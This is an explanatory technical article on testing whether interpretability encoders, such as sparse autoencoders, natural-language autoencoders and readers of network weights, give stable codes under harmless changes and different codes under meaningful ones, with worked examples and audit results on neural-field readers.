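# Invariance and sensitivity tests for learned encoders in interpretability

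## What learned encoders do and what the two tests ask

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs. It studies the network's *weights* and *activations*. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A small network that plays an Atari game may have fourteen thousand of them, while a large language model has billions. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. Each layer of a language model computes one vector for each word or piece of a word in a text, and "an activation" here means that whole vector.

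People cannot read weights or activations directly, so researchers train a second system to translate them. An *encoder* is a trained function that maps an input (weights, activations or text) to a *code*, which may be a vector, a set of active features, a label or a piece of text. The *target model* is the network researchers want to explain.

A code is useful only if it depends on the right things. Suppose an auditor runs an encoder on a company's model and gets the label "fine-tuned to flatter users". Renumbering the model's internal units does not change its behaviour, so it should not change the label. If the auditor instead runs the encoder on a model that does not flatter users, the label should change. *Invariance* means that the code stays the same under changes that do not matter for the purpose at hand. *Sensitivity* means that the code differs between inputs whose differences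 do matter. Each property has its own test, and an encoder can pass either test while failing the other.

### Three kinds of encoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a few active features from a very large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the encoder as $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The resulting code has many more entries than the activation, but only a few are active on any one input. A decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per entry, and training minimises the reconstruction error together with a penalty on active entries. To interpret a feature, one can collect the inputs on which it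 is most active or, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also suggests, intervene on the target model along the feature's direction and observe the effect. A person, or quite often another language model, then writes a label. When the feature labelled "legal citations" is active, the user concludes that the target model represents legal citations at that point in the text.

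A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) also takes one activation, but its code is ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models. The verbalizer, which is the encoder, receives the activation in place of a word's vector in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The user can read the description directly, without a labelling step. For example, descriptions of activations at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit. The researchers concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 already represented the rhyme word for the next line, then checked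 this by intervening on the activation.

A *weight reader* takes all or part of another network's weights as input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe a general scheme in which $z = \phi(\theta)$ compresses the weights $\theta$ into a vector and $y = g(z)$ predicts a property from it, such as the network's test accuracy. In *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), the input is one layer's weight matrix and the output is a list of yes-or-no attributes. Newer readers produce text. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) starts with the difference that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, adds a question, and trains a small adapter that lets the fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used no trained reader and instead gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, the weights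 of small networks as text or as arrays in a Python session. In each case, the user hopes to find out what a network learned to do, or what a round of fine-tuning changed, without having to guess which inputs would reveal it.

### Invariance and separation

The exact definitions come from the mathematics of symmetry. Take a set of changes that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations of the plane; mathematicians call such a set a group. Write $gx$ for the result of applying the change $g$ to the input $x$. The *orbit* of $x$, in the definition that Kogan (2023) gives in *Invariants*, is everything reachable from $x$ by some change in the group. Orbits never overlap, so they sort all possible inputs into classes. Two requirements on an encoder $f$ follow:

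- Invariance: $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every harmless change $g$.
- Separation: if $f(x) = f(y)$, then $x$ and $y$ lie in the same orbit.

Statisticians call a function with both properties a *maximal invariant*. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, describe it as an invariant function that takes a different value on each orbit. For rotations of the plane, the orbits are circles around the origin, and the distance from the origin is a maximal invariant because rotation doesn't change it and two points at the same distance always lie on the same circle. A constant function, such as one that returns 7 for every point, is invariant under any group, but as Kogan notes, it is of no use for describing the orbits.

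Many cases lie between these two. A function can separate the orbits of nearly all inputs and still merge a whole family of orbits. In one of Kogan's examples, each point $(x, y)$ moves sideways to $(x + ty, y)$. Every horizontal line is an orbit except the $x$-axis, where each point stays fixed and is its own orbit. The function $f(x, y) = y$ is invariant and takes a different value on each line, but it returns 0 for every point on the axis.

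Network weights offer the clearest case of invariance in interpretability. A network with one hidden layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Reordering its hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$ replaces $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and because $P^\top P$ is the identity, the two reorderings cancel and the network still computes the same function. The Atari policies that Kundu trained have two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the same policy can be written as $(64!)^2$, or about $10^{178}$, different weight files. An encoder that reads weights should give all of these files the same code.

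Orbits depend on which changes the tester lists. Han and colleagues list other changes that don't alter the function some networks compute, such as rescaling the weights in front of a batch-normalisation layer, which divides the scale out again. Including these changes makes the orbits larger.

### Why separation is usually relaxed

Full separation is hard to get. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, study readers that describe a network by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, or probes, so reordering its hidden units doesn't change the description. For networks with smooth (strictly, analytic) activation functions such as tanh, they prove that $2q + 1$ probes are enough to tell any two different functions apart, where $q$ is the number of weights, and that almost any choice of probes will do. For one of Kundu's Atari policies that comes to 27,173 probes,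 far more than anyone uses in practice. For ReLU networks, no finite number is enough. Given any finite set of probes on a line, three hidden units can produce a triangular bump that fits between two neighbouring probes. Two networks with the bump in different places between those probes compute different functions but give the same output on every probe.

Hardly anyone wants full separation. Two networks that learned the same task from different random starting points compute slightly different functions, so they lie in different orbits, but a reader that identifies the training task should still give them the same label. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) supplies the theory. It starts with the predictions someone wants to make and treats two inputs as equivalent when none of those predictions depends on the difference between them. A maximal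 invariant for that equivalence keeps exactly the information those predictions require. The paper's example is a sequence of fair coin flips. Storing 1,000 flips in order takes 1,000 bits, but if no prediction depends on the order, it is enough to store the number of heads, which fits in ten bits.

For a learned encoder, we therefore require sensitivity instead of separation, meaning that $f(x) \neq f(y)$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ in a way the user relies on. If two inputs lie in different orbits but don't differ in any way the user cares about, the encoder may map them to the same output or to different ones.

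Both tests therefore depend on the encoder's purpose. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes how some researchers use SAE features to tell languages apart, while others remove language identity from text representations so that a search finds matching documents across languages. Translation is a meaningful change for the first group but a harmless one for the second.

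The mathematics also fits language poorly. Dubois and colleagues require only an equivalence relation, not a group, but even then a series of harmless changes must be harmless overall, and ten harmless rewordings in a row can change a sentence's meaning. Requiring codes to be exactly equal is also too strict, since an NLA's verbalizer samples its text at random and may word the same activation differently on a second run. In practice, testers state a limited list of changes and a measure of how close two codes must be.

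### From software testing to encoders

Pairing the two tests is a practice older than interpretability. Software engineers have long tested programs as black boxes, by their inputs and outputs alone. One branch, metamorphic testing, deals with programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester may not know the sine of a number $x$, for example, but does know that it must equal the sine of $\pi - x$. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should not change the prediction, such as swapping "Cuba" for "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. Its directional-expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList's remaining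 test type, the minimum functionality test, is a set of simple labelled examples. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of perturbation to large language models.

The main feature that carries over to encoders is that neither test needs correct answers. Nobody has a definitive list of what an activation contains, but a researcher can still change the text and compare the two codes. The directional test does need to be stricter for encoders. A sentiment model that returned "neutral" for every tweet would pass both the invariance test and the "You are lame." test, because its prediction would never change and so never become more positive. A sensitivity test for an encoder must therefore require the code to change.

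### Why reconstruction error and accuracy are not enough

Researchers already score encoders in other ways, and for SAEs and NLAs the standard score is reconstruction error. That score works against invariance. Suppose a harmless rewording moves the activation from $x$ to $x'$, and the encoder gives both the same code. The decoder then returns one vector $d$ for both, and whatever $d$ is,

$$\|x - d\|^2 + \|x' - d\|^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|^2 .$$

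The right-hand side is the price of invariance, and it rises with the distance that the rewording moved the activation. An encoder with no reconstruction error at all must give different codes to any two activations that differ, for good reasons or bad. (Dubois and colleagues get around this in one of their image compressors by encoding an altered image and training the decoder to produce the unaltered one.)

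A low error doesn't guarantee sensitivity either. The error is an average, so an encoder can lose a distinction that is rare, or that moves the activation only a little, with almost no increase in error. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs with mixed-up features had lower reconstruction error than an SAE built from the correct ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, accordingly treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. NLAs raise a further worry, because the score measures the reconstructed vector while the user reads the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reconstruction objective forces that text to be readable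 or related to the activation's content. To keep it readable, they rely on how they initialise the two models and on a penalty for drifting from that initialisation.

Task accuracy is the usual score for weight readers, but it is a poor measure of invariance because a test set normally holds only one version of each network. A weight reader that is right on 90% of networks both before and after their units are reordered may still give different labels to as many as 20% of them, if its errors fall on different networks each time. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) likewise found that image and speech encoders with similar task scores differed substantially in how far their codes moved under controlled changes to the input.

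A reader can also be accurate without using the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) observes that 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs are enough to suggest that a network classifies CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three character-level language models and asked which language each had learned. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which would have scored 100% on a test set of only English models, but one of the three had learned from Python code and another from romanised Japanese.

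## Choosing changes that should not affect the code

An invariance test starts with a list of changes to the input, all of which must be harmless. If a change on the list alters what the target model does, an encoder that gives a new code is right, but the test counts it as wrong. A tester can often prove that a change to weights is harmless with a line of algebra, but people have to judge whether a change to text is.

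### Exact changes to weights

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use "symmetry" for any transformation of a network's parameters that leaves its function unchanged. The standard examples are easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and one output:

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j x + b_j) + c$$

Here neuron $j$ has incoming weight $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$. Reordering the neurons, the harmless change from the previous section, only reorders the terms of this sum.

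Rescaling works because $\text{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $s$. Multiply a neuron's incoming weight and bias by $s$, divide its outgoing weight by $s$, and the two factors cancel:

$$\frac{v_j}{s}\,\text{ReLU}(s w_j x + s b_j) = v_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j x + b_j)$$

A negative $s$ would not work, because the neuron would then switch on for the inputs that used to switch it off.

Some networks use a sine in place of ReLU. They are common as *neural fields*, which are small networks that each store one picture: the network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. A sine neuron computes $\sin(\omega(wx + b))$, where $\omega$ is a fixed frequency. The sine repeats every $2\pi$, so adding $2\pi k/\omega$ to the bias, for any whole number $k$, changes nothing:

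$$\sin\!\big(\omega(wx + b + 2\pi k/\omega)\big) = \sin\!\big(\omega(wx + b) + 2\pi k\big) = \sin\!\big(\omega(wx+b)\big)$$

For a sine activation, $\sin(-z) = -\sin z$, so negating a unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling is not harmless, since $\sin(2z)$ is not $2\sin z$. The list of harmless changes therefore depends on the activation function.

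Rescaling neurons as well as reordering them makes the orbits of a ReLU network far larger. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) finds that, in a network with $K$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons, each of the $(N!)^K$ orderings belongs to a surface of weights with identical output. This surface has $KN$ dimensions, one for each neuron's scale.

### A two-neuron example

Take the function

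$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(3x)$$

and list its parameters neuron by neuron, in the order incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight: $(1, 1, 2, 3, 0, -1)$. Now rescale the first neuron by 4 and swap the two neurons. The list becomes $(3, 0, -1, 4, 4, 0.5)$, and the formula becomes $-\text{ReLU}(3x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(4x+4)$. At $x = 1$ the old version gives $4 - 3 = 1$ and the new one gives $-3 + 4 = 1$. At $x = -0.5$ both give 1 again. The function has not changed at all, but the parameter vector has moved by $\sqrt{33.25}$, or about 5.8.

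Changing only the second outgoing weight of the original network, from $-1$ to $+1$, moves the parameter vector by just 2 but raises $f(1)$ from 1 to 7. The harmless rescaling by a factor of 4 moved the vector nearly three times as far, and a factor of 1,000 would have moved it several hundred times as far. The distance between two networks' weights therefore doesn't indicate whether the networks compute the same function.

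In the same example, the damaged network still gives 1 at $x = -0.5$, because its second neuron is off for every $x$ below zero. A tester who tried only negative inputs could therefore mistake the sign flip for a harmless change, although it is harmless if the network never receives a positive input in use. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that some symmetries arise from the structure of the data, in addition to those that hold for every input. A list of harmless changes should therefore state which inputs it covers.

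### Checking exact changes on a computer

The algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but a real encoder receives rounded numbers. The program that produces them may also have a bug, such as reordering the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones. Testers therefore run both versions of the network on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for neural fields of simple shapes, handwritten digits and small photographs. In their main tests on ReLU fields, they used powers of two from 1/16 to 16 as scale factors. Computers store a number as a fraction times a power of two, so multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and causes no rounding. In full precision, the largest difference they found between an original field and its transformed version was $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

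Some of the readers that Cha and colleagues used were language models that received the weights as text with six significant digits. Rounding matters here because it affects the two versions differently. Cha and colleagues ran the networks defined by the printed numbers, and the largest difference they found was $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$. At most one of the 4,096 points per shape switched between shape and background.

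A larger error could still hide between those points, so they also derived a bound that covers the whole picture. Write hats for the rounded values, $M_j$ for the largest value neuron $j$ can reach on the picture, and $\delta_j$ for the most that rounding its incoming weights and bias can alter that value. Then

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; |c - \hat c| + \sum_j \big(|v_j - \hat v_j|\,M_j + |\hat v_j|\,\delta_j\big)$$

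In the two-neuron example, suppose we rescale the first neuron by 3 instead of 4. Its outgoing weight becomes 2/3, which prints as 0.667 to three digits. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the rescaled neuron never exceeds 6, so the rounding error is at most $0.00033 \times 6 = 0.002$, reached at $x = 1$. For the six-digit fields, the bound on the difference between the two printed versions was $7.45 \times 10^{-5}$ for shapes and $4.82 \times 10^{-4}$ for digits. The bound for digits is less than 0.05% of the brightness range.

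For the sine fields, they had only point checks. In a public collection of photograph fields, they compared each transformed field with its original at 1,280 points and found no difference above $1.52 \times 10^{-14}$. They call this a diagnostic, not a certificate, because the theorem on probes from Sarangi and colleagues requires 2,503 points for fields with 1,251 parameters each, in general position and in exact arithmetic. No finite number of points is enough for ReLU networks, but Sarangi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for networks with bounded weights and inputs. If two such networks agree on enough randomly drawn inputs, they are very probably close on average over inputs drawn the same way. Point checks are therefore good for catching bugs, but proving that a change is harmless requires algebra.

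The tester must also keep the numerical precision fixed. Many systems run networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Whole-period shifts have no effect in exact arithmetic, but when Cha and colleagues tried them in bfloat16 on 32 fields, the output changed visibly, by as much as 0.13 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Rounding is the likely cause. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can move a bias by 0.002. At a frequency of 30, that can shift the phase of every neuron by 0.06 radians.

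Cha and colleagues computed both the original and the transformed fields in 64-bit arithmetic and passed them to the same 32-bit reader, because comparing a bfloat16 original with a 64-bit transformed copy would have mixed the effect of the transformation with the effect of the change in precision. For HiddenProbe, the reader that Sarangi and colleagues introduced, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic changed 2.2% to 2.4% of predictions on untransformed fields.

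### Changes that people have to judge

Many useful changes are not exact. Suppose a tester trains a second neural field on the same photograph of a cat, from a new random start. A reader that names the subject should output "cat" both times, but the two stored pictures differ a little. Cha and colleagues fitted 192 photographs twice each. The two fits of a photograph typically agreed to 35.0 decibels, which converts to a difference of about 1.8% of the brightness range, more than thirty times the larger of the two six-digit rounding bounds above. Blurring the photographs before fitting cut the difference to about 0.3%, but only because it removed detail that a reader might need. The fits' error against the original photographs rose from 2.5% to about 9%. A reader that changes its answer between two fits may be responding to a real difference in the picture, so Cha and colleagues report refitting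 separately from the exact changes.

For encoders that read a language model's activations, almost every candidate change rests on judgment rather than proof. The tester rewords a text, alters its formatting or translates it, then compares the codes. The tester can't prove mathematically that "The judge fell ill, so they postponed the trial" means the same as "The judge's illness delayed the trial". Most readers would accept the pair, but a lawyer might object that one can delay a trial by an hour without postponing it. Extra spaces at the start of a line make no difference in a letter, but they can change what a Python program does. French speakers must choose between a formal and an informal "you", and an English translation loses that distinction, which matters if the code is supposed to represent politeness.

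So people need to check a sample of the pairs. The question they answer should match the test's purpose, because two texts can make the same claim without being equally polite. Including some pairs whose meaning the tester changed on purpose helps expose raters who answer "same" every time. The results should report the share of pairs that raters reject. If they reject 5%, up to 5 percentage points of the measured disagreement may come from the encoder responding correctly to a real change.

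Two problems remain even when all the raters agree. First, an activation belongs to a single position in the text, and rewording can move or remove the word at that position, so the tester has to choose what to compare, such as the last position in each version, or whether a feature is active anywhere in the sentence. Second, raters judge what a text means to people, whereas the encoder describes what the target model computed. If the model misinterprets an unusual wording, its activation should differ, and so should a good encoder's output. A tester can catch some of these cases by giving the target model the same question about both versions and setting aside pairs where its answers differ. This misses cases where the model reaches the same answer through different computations.

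### The purpose decides what is harmless

Even an exact symmetry can be ignored only for some questions. In the earlier network $f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(3x)$, the first neuron outputs 2 at $x = 1$, so an error that added 0.1 to its outgoing weight would raise $f(1)$ by 0.2. After rescaling by 4, the neuron outputs 8, and the same error would raise $f(1)$ by 0.8. The two networks compute the same function, but the rescaled one is four times as sensitive to an error in that weight. An encoder that predicts how much a network's performance would drop if its weights were stored less precisely should give these two networks different codes.

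In *Symmetries in Weight Space Learning*, Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025) show that whether redundancy in a model's weights matters depends on the quantity being predicted from them. Their main case is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune a language model. LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ has the same product, so many pairs describe one fine-tuned model. The readers in *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) take such pairs as input and predict, for example, the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the product, so a reader that predicts it can ignore the choice of $R$. Kiwitt and colleagues show that a reader that always removes this redundancy may be unable to represent some other targets. Cha and colleagues mention parameter sensitivity as one such target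 when they cite this work.

Reordering neurons can matter too, for example when an investigator wants to know whether one company's model is a fine-tuned copy of another's. Fine-tuning normally leaves each neuron in its place, so a shared order is evidence of a common origin, and an encoder that ignores order discards that evidence. Sarangi and colleagues avoid the issue by limiting their theory to properties that depend only on the function a network computes.

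### Three ways to build invariance in

After choosing the changes, a designer can try to design the encoder to be invariant to them. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* lists three methods: converting every network to a standard form, using an architecture that respects the symmetry, or training on transformed copies. Their guarantees differ greatly.

**Canonical form.** For ReLU fields with one hidden layer, Cha and colleagues rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 1, then sort the neurons by their numbers. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron, $(1, 1, 2)$, becomes $(0.71, 0.71, 2.83)$ and the second, $(3, 0, -1)$, becomes $(1, 0, -3)$. The rescaled first neuron, $(4, 4, 0.5)$, also becomes $(0.71, 0.71, 2.83)$, so both versions of the network give the same list. The network with the flipped sign gives a different list because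 its second neuron becomes $(1, 0, 3)$.

In exact arithmetic, any encoder that reads this list is invariant to reordering and rescaling, and the list still determines the function completely. However, this guarantee covers only the changes the designer planned for. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $1.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ are the same function but have different canonical forms. The encoder must also train on canonical inputs, because if the designer adds the conversion only at test time, the encoder receives inputs unlike any it has seen.

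Sorting can also turn a small change into a large one. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) show in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* that sorting a list of single numbers preserves distances between orbits, so a small change to the list stays small. This isn't true for neurons, because each neuron is a group of numbers. Suppose two neurons have first entries 0.500 and 0.501 and very different outgoing weights. A tiny change to one first entry can reverse their order, which greatly changes the canonical list.

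**Invariant architecture.** A designer can instead build the invariance into the encoder's architecture, so that it holds however the encoder is trained. An encoder that applies the same function to every neuron and then averages the results cannot depend on the order of the neurons. An encoder that receives only the target network's outputs on chosen inputs has the broadest guarantee, because it is invariant to every change that preserves the network's function, including changes nobody has listed.

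Encoders that also read hidden activations lose that protection. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost every network with an activation function such as tanh, the hidden responses determine the weights once there are slightly more probes than units in the widest layer. The encoder can then detect everything that varies along the orbit, so the designer has to remove each dependence separately. HiddenProbe treats neurons as a set, which removes the dependence on their order. Cha and colleagues removed the dependence on whole-period shifts in sine fields by wrapping each neuron's input into a single period. This left the dependence on sign changes, which they removed in another version by giving the encoder products of a neuron's responses to different probes, since $(-a)(-b) = ab$.

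Such guarantees can also tie an encoder to one type of target network. In *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying*, Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues (2023) object that the early permutation-respecting encoders work only for a few carefully chosen architectures. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add, in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space*, that someone must adapt these encoders by hand to each new architecture. Both groups say that later encoders, which treat a network as a graph, handle more varied architectures.

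**Training on transformed copies.** The designer shows the encoder many transformed versions of each network with the same label, or adds a penalty when the outputs differ. Andreis and colleagues chose such a penalty so that one encoder could read many architectures. Training this way pushes the encoder towards agreement on the changes it saw, but does not guarantee it. One of Cha and colleagues' readers, trained on one-period shifts, still changed 18.0% of its predictions under such shifts and 43.5% under three-period shifts. Training also cannot cover the whole orbit, because there is no uniform way to sample from all positive scale factors or all whole numbers of periods.

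The success of such training is also easy to misjudge. *Text2Weight* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates network weights from a text description and was trained with a penalty for treating reordered weights inconsistently. Without the penalty, the accuracy of the generated classifiers fell by less than 0.6 percentage points on each of three datasets. This small drop doesn't show whether the penalty achieved its aim, because accuracy doesn't measure consistency under reordering.

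Designers have fewer options for text. They can standardise some formatting, for instance by stripping extra spaces from ordinary prose, which works like a canonical form. But nobody has a formula that maps all paraphrases of a sentence to one standard sentence, so the practical option for rewording is to train on reworded copies and then measure how much the codes still change.

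## Measuring invariance, with readers of network weights as the example

After listing the harmless changes, a tester applies them to each input and measures how much the code changes. The right measure depends on whether the code is a vector, a label or an answer that varies from run to run.

### Distances between vector codes

A test for vector codes applies two randomly chosen harmless changes to one input, encodes both versions and measures the distance between the two codes. Averaging over many inputs gives the mean distance within an orbit. The mean is zero only if the two codes matched for every sampled input. Any other value is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the codes. Dividing every code by 1,000 divides the mean distance by 1,000, although the codes still hold the same information.

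Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, therefore compare this distance with the distance between unrelated inputs:

$$\text{sens} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|}$$

In the numerator, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two versions of one input, while $x$ and $x'$ in the denominator are any two inputs from the dataset. Speicher and colleagues tested image encoders on pictures made by pasting an object onto a background, so the two pictures in a pair could share both and differ only in, say, rotation. They estimated each average from 10,000 pairs. If the codes for two versions of one network are 0.3 apart on average, and those for two randomly chosen networks are 6 apart, sens is 0.05. At a value of 1, a harmless change moves the code as far as replacing the input with a different one.

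A low average can still hide large failures. A sens of 0.05 may mean that every code moves slightly, or that one in twenty moves the full typical distance while the rest don't move at all. An auditor would care about the difference, so it helps to report the spread of the distances too.

An older score works on one entry of the code at a time. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, divide the squared change in entry $i$ under a deformation $T$ by that entry's variance over the dataset:

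$$s_i(x) = \frac{\big(f_i(x) - f_i(Tx)\big)^2}{\text{Var}(f_i)}$$

Two unrelated inputs would score 2 on average, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Entries that barely vary make the denominator tiny, so Rifai and colleagues averaged over only the 20% of entries with the highest variance. When they slightly shifted, rotated and slanted handwritten digits, an ordinary one-layer encoder scored 8.23, and a two-layer encoder they had trained for invariance scored 1.95. The two-layer encoder was clearly more invariant, but a slight deformation still moved its code about as far as switching to another digit would have.

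### Accuracy and disagreement for labels

When the code is a label, the tester can simply count how often it changes. That count divided by the number of inputs is the disagreement rate. If the correct labels are known, each change is one of three kinds. Let $r$ be the share of inputs whose label goes from correct to wrong, $u$ the share that goes from wrong to correct, and $q$ the share that goes from one wrong label to another. Cha and colleagues, in their audit of weight readers, use the identities

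$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = u - r, \qquad \text{disagreement} = r + u + q.$$

One reader of network weights classified 200 neural fields of handwritten digits. It got 132 right before a harmless change and 111 right after it, a loss of 10.5 percentage points. The change altered 76 of its labels: 38 went from correct to wrong, 17 from wrong to correct, and 21 from one wrong digit to another. The disagreement rate was therefore 38%, about 3.6 times the loss in accuracy, so comparing only the two accuracies would understate how many labels changed.

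The disagreement rate expected by chance is a natural upper reference point. If a reader's original labels are spread evenly over six classes and its new labels are independent of them, the two will agree one time in six, so the disagreement rate will be about 83%. For ten classes it will be about 90%.

Error bars should not count transformed copies of one picture as new pictures, because even a hundred copies of a single field provide information only about that field. Cha and colleagues therefore treat each picture as one unit. They keep all its versions together in either the training or the test data. When they resample the data to compute an interval, they draw whole pictures, including every version and every trained reader's prediction.

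### How much variation comes from harmless changes

Labels also hide movement that stops short of a flip. If a reader returns a probability for each class, Cha and colleagues split the variation in those probabilities into two parts. $V_g$ is the average squared distance between the output for one version of an input and the mean output over that input's versions. $V_o$ is the average squared distance between those means and the overall mean. The orbit-variance share is

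$$G_o = \frac{V_g}{V_g + V_o}.$$

In an example with two inputs, each in two versions, the reader outputs probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) for the versions of the first input, and (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) for those of the second. Each output lies a squared distance of 0.02 from its input's mean, so $V_g = 0.02$. The two means, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), each lie a squared distance of 0.125 from the overall mean, so $V_o = 0.125$ and the share $V_g/(V_g + V_o)$ is about 14%. Neither input's predicted label changes between versions, so the disagreement rate is zero.

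The share depends on how many versions the tester uses. With 16 versions of each input, a reader whose outputs were pure noise would score about 15/16, or 0.94, rather than 1. On digit fields, Cha and colleagues found shares between 0.86 and 0.89 for readers of hidden activations or weight statistics, close to the score for pure noise. Readers that used only the field's output colours scored below one in a billion.

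The share measures how much a reader's outputs move across versions of the input. It is calculated without the correct labels, so it can't be used to predict whether averaging the reader's probabilities over many versions will improve accuracy. Even when the share is large, averaging often fails to cancel the errors. It cut the accuracy of a reader of weight statistics on digits from 31.6% to 12.9%, while a reader of hidden activations on photographs gained 1.6 points. Another digit reader had a share of 0.89 and gained only 0.3 points.

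Cha and colleagues separately compared how much readers varied across harmless changes, which rewrite a network without altering its picture, and how much they varied between separate fits of the same photograph. For all 18 trained readers that used hidden activations or weights, harmless changes accounted for at least 85% of the combined variation.

### Shapes and digits

The simplest part of the audit used ReLU fields with one hidden layer. There were 480 fields of six shapes (circle, square, diamond, triangle, cross and ring), with 120 held out for testing, and 1,000 fields of handwritten digits, with 200 held out. The harmless change randomly reordered the neurons and randomly rescaled each one. The table gives accuracy before and after the change, followed by the disagreement rate, all in percent.

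| What the reader uses | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: disagreement | Digits: accuracy | Digits: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights as one list | 32.5 → 20.0 | 75.0 | 13.5 → 7.0 | 89.5 |
| 28 summary statistics of the weights | 96.7 → 24.2 | 75.0 | 33.0 → 11.5 | 89.0 |
| Neurons as an unordered set | 96.7 → 20.0 | 80.8 | 68.5 → 20.0 | 83.5 |
| The same set, with training on transformed copies | 100.0 → 95.0 | 5.0 | 66.0 → 55.5 | 38.0 |
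| Statistics of normalised weights | 97.5 → 97.5 | 0.0 | 33.5 → 33.5 | 0.0 |
| Set of normalised neurons | 95.0 → 95.0 | 0.0 | 69.0 → 69.0 | 0.0 |
| Normalised and sorted weights as one list | 71.7 → 71.7 | 0.0 | 33.5 → 33.5 | 0.0 |
| The field's output at 81 points | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 → 74.0 | 0.0 |

The set reader's failure best shows why testing reordering alone is not enough to establish invariance. The reader is designed to ignore the order of the neurons, and reordering alone left its accuracy on shapes at 96.7%. Rescaling alone cut accuracy to 26.7%. With both changes, its accuracy was 20.0%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and its disagreement rate was 80.8%, close to the 83% expected of unrelated labels.

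Cha and colleagues sorted the test fields by how well they matched the original pictures, to check whether poor fits had caused the drop in accuracy. Even on the best-fitting quarter of the shapes, the set reader's accuracy fell from 100% to 20%.

Normalising each neuron's scale before training removed the problem with little loss of accuracy. With normalisation, the set reader's accuracy was 1.7 points lower on unchanged shapes and half a point higher on digits. Invariant readers still differed greatly in accuracy. Sorting the normalised weights into one list gives an input that is just as invariant as the normalised statistics, but the reader that used it got only 71.7% of shapes right, compared with 97.5% for the reader that used the statistics.

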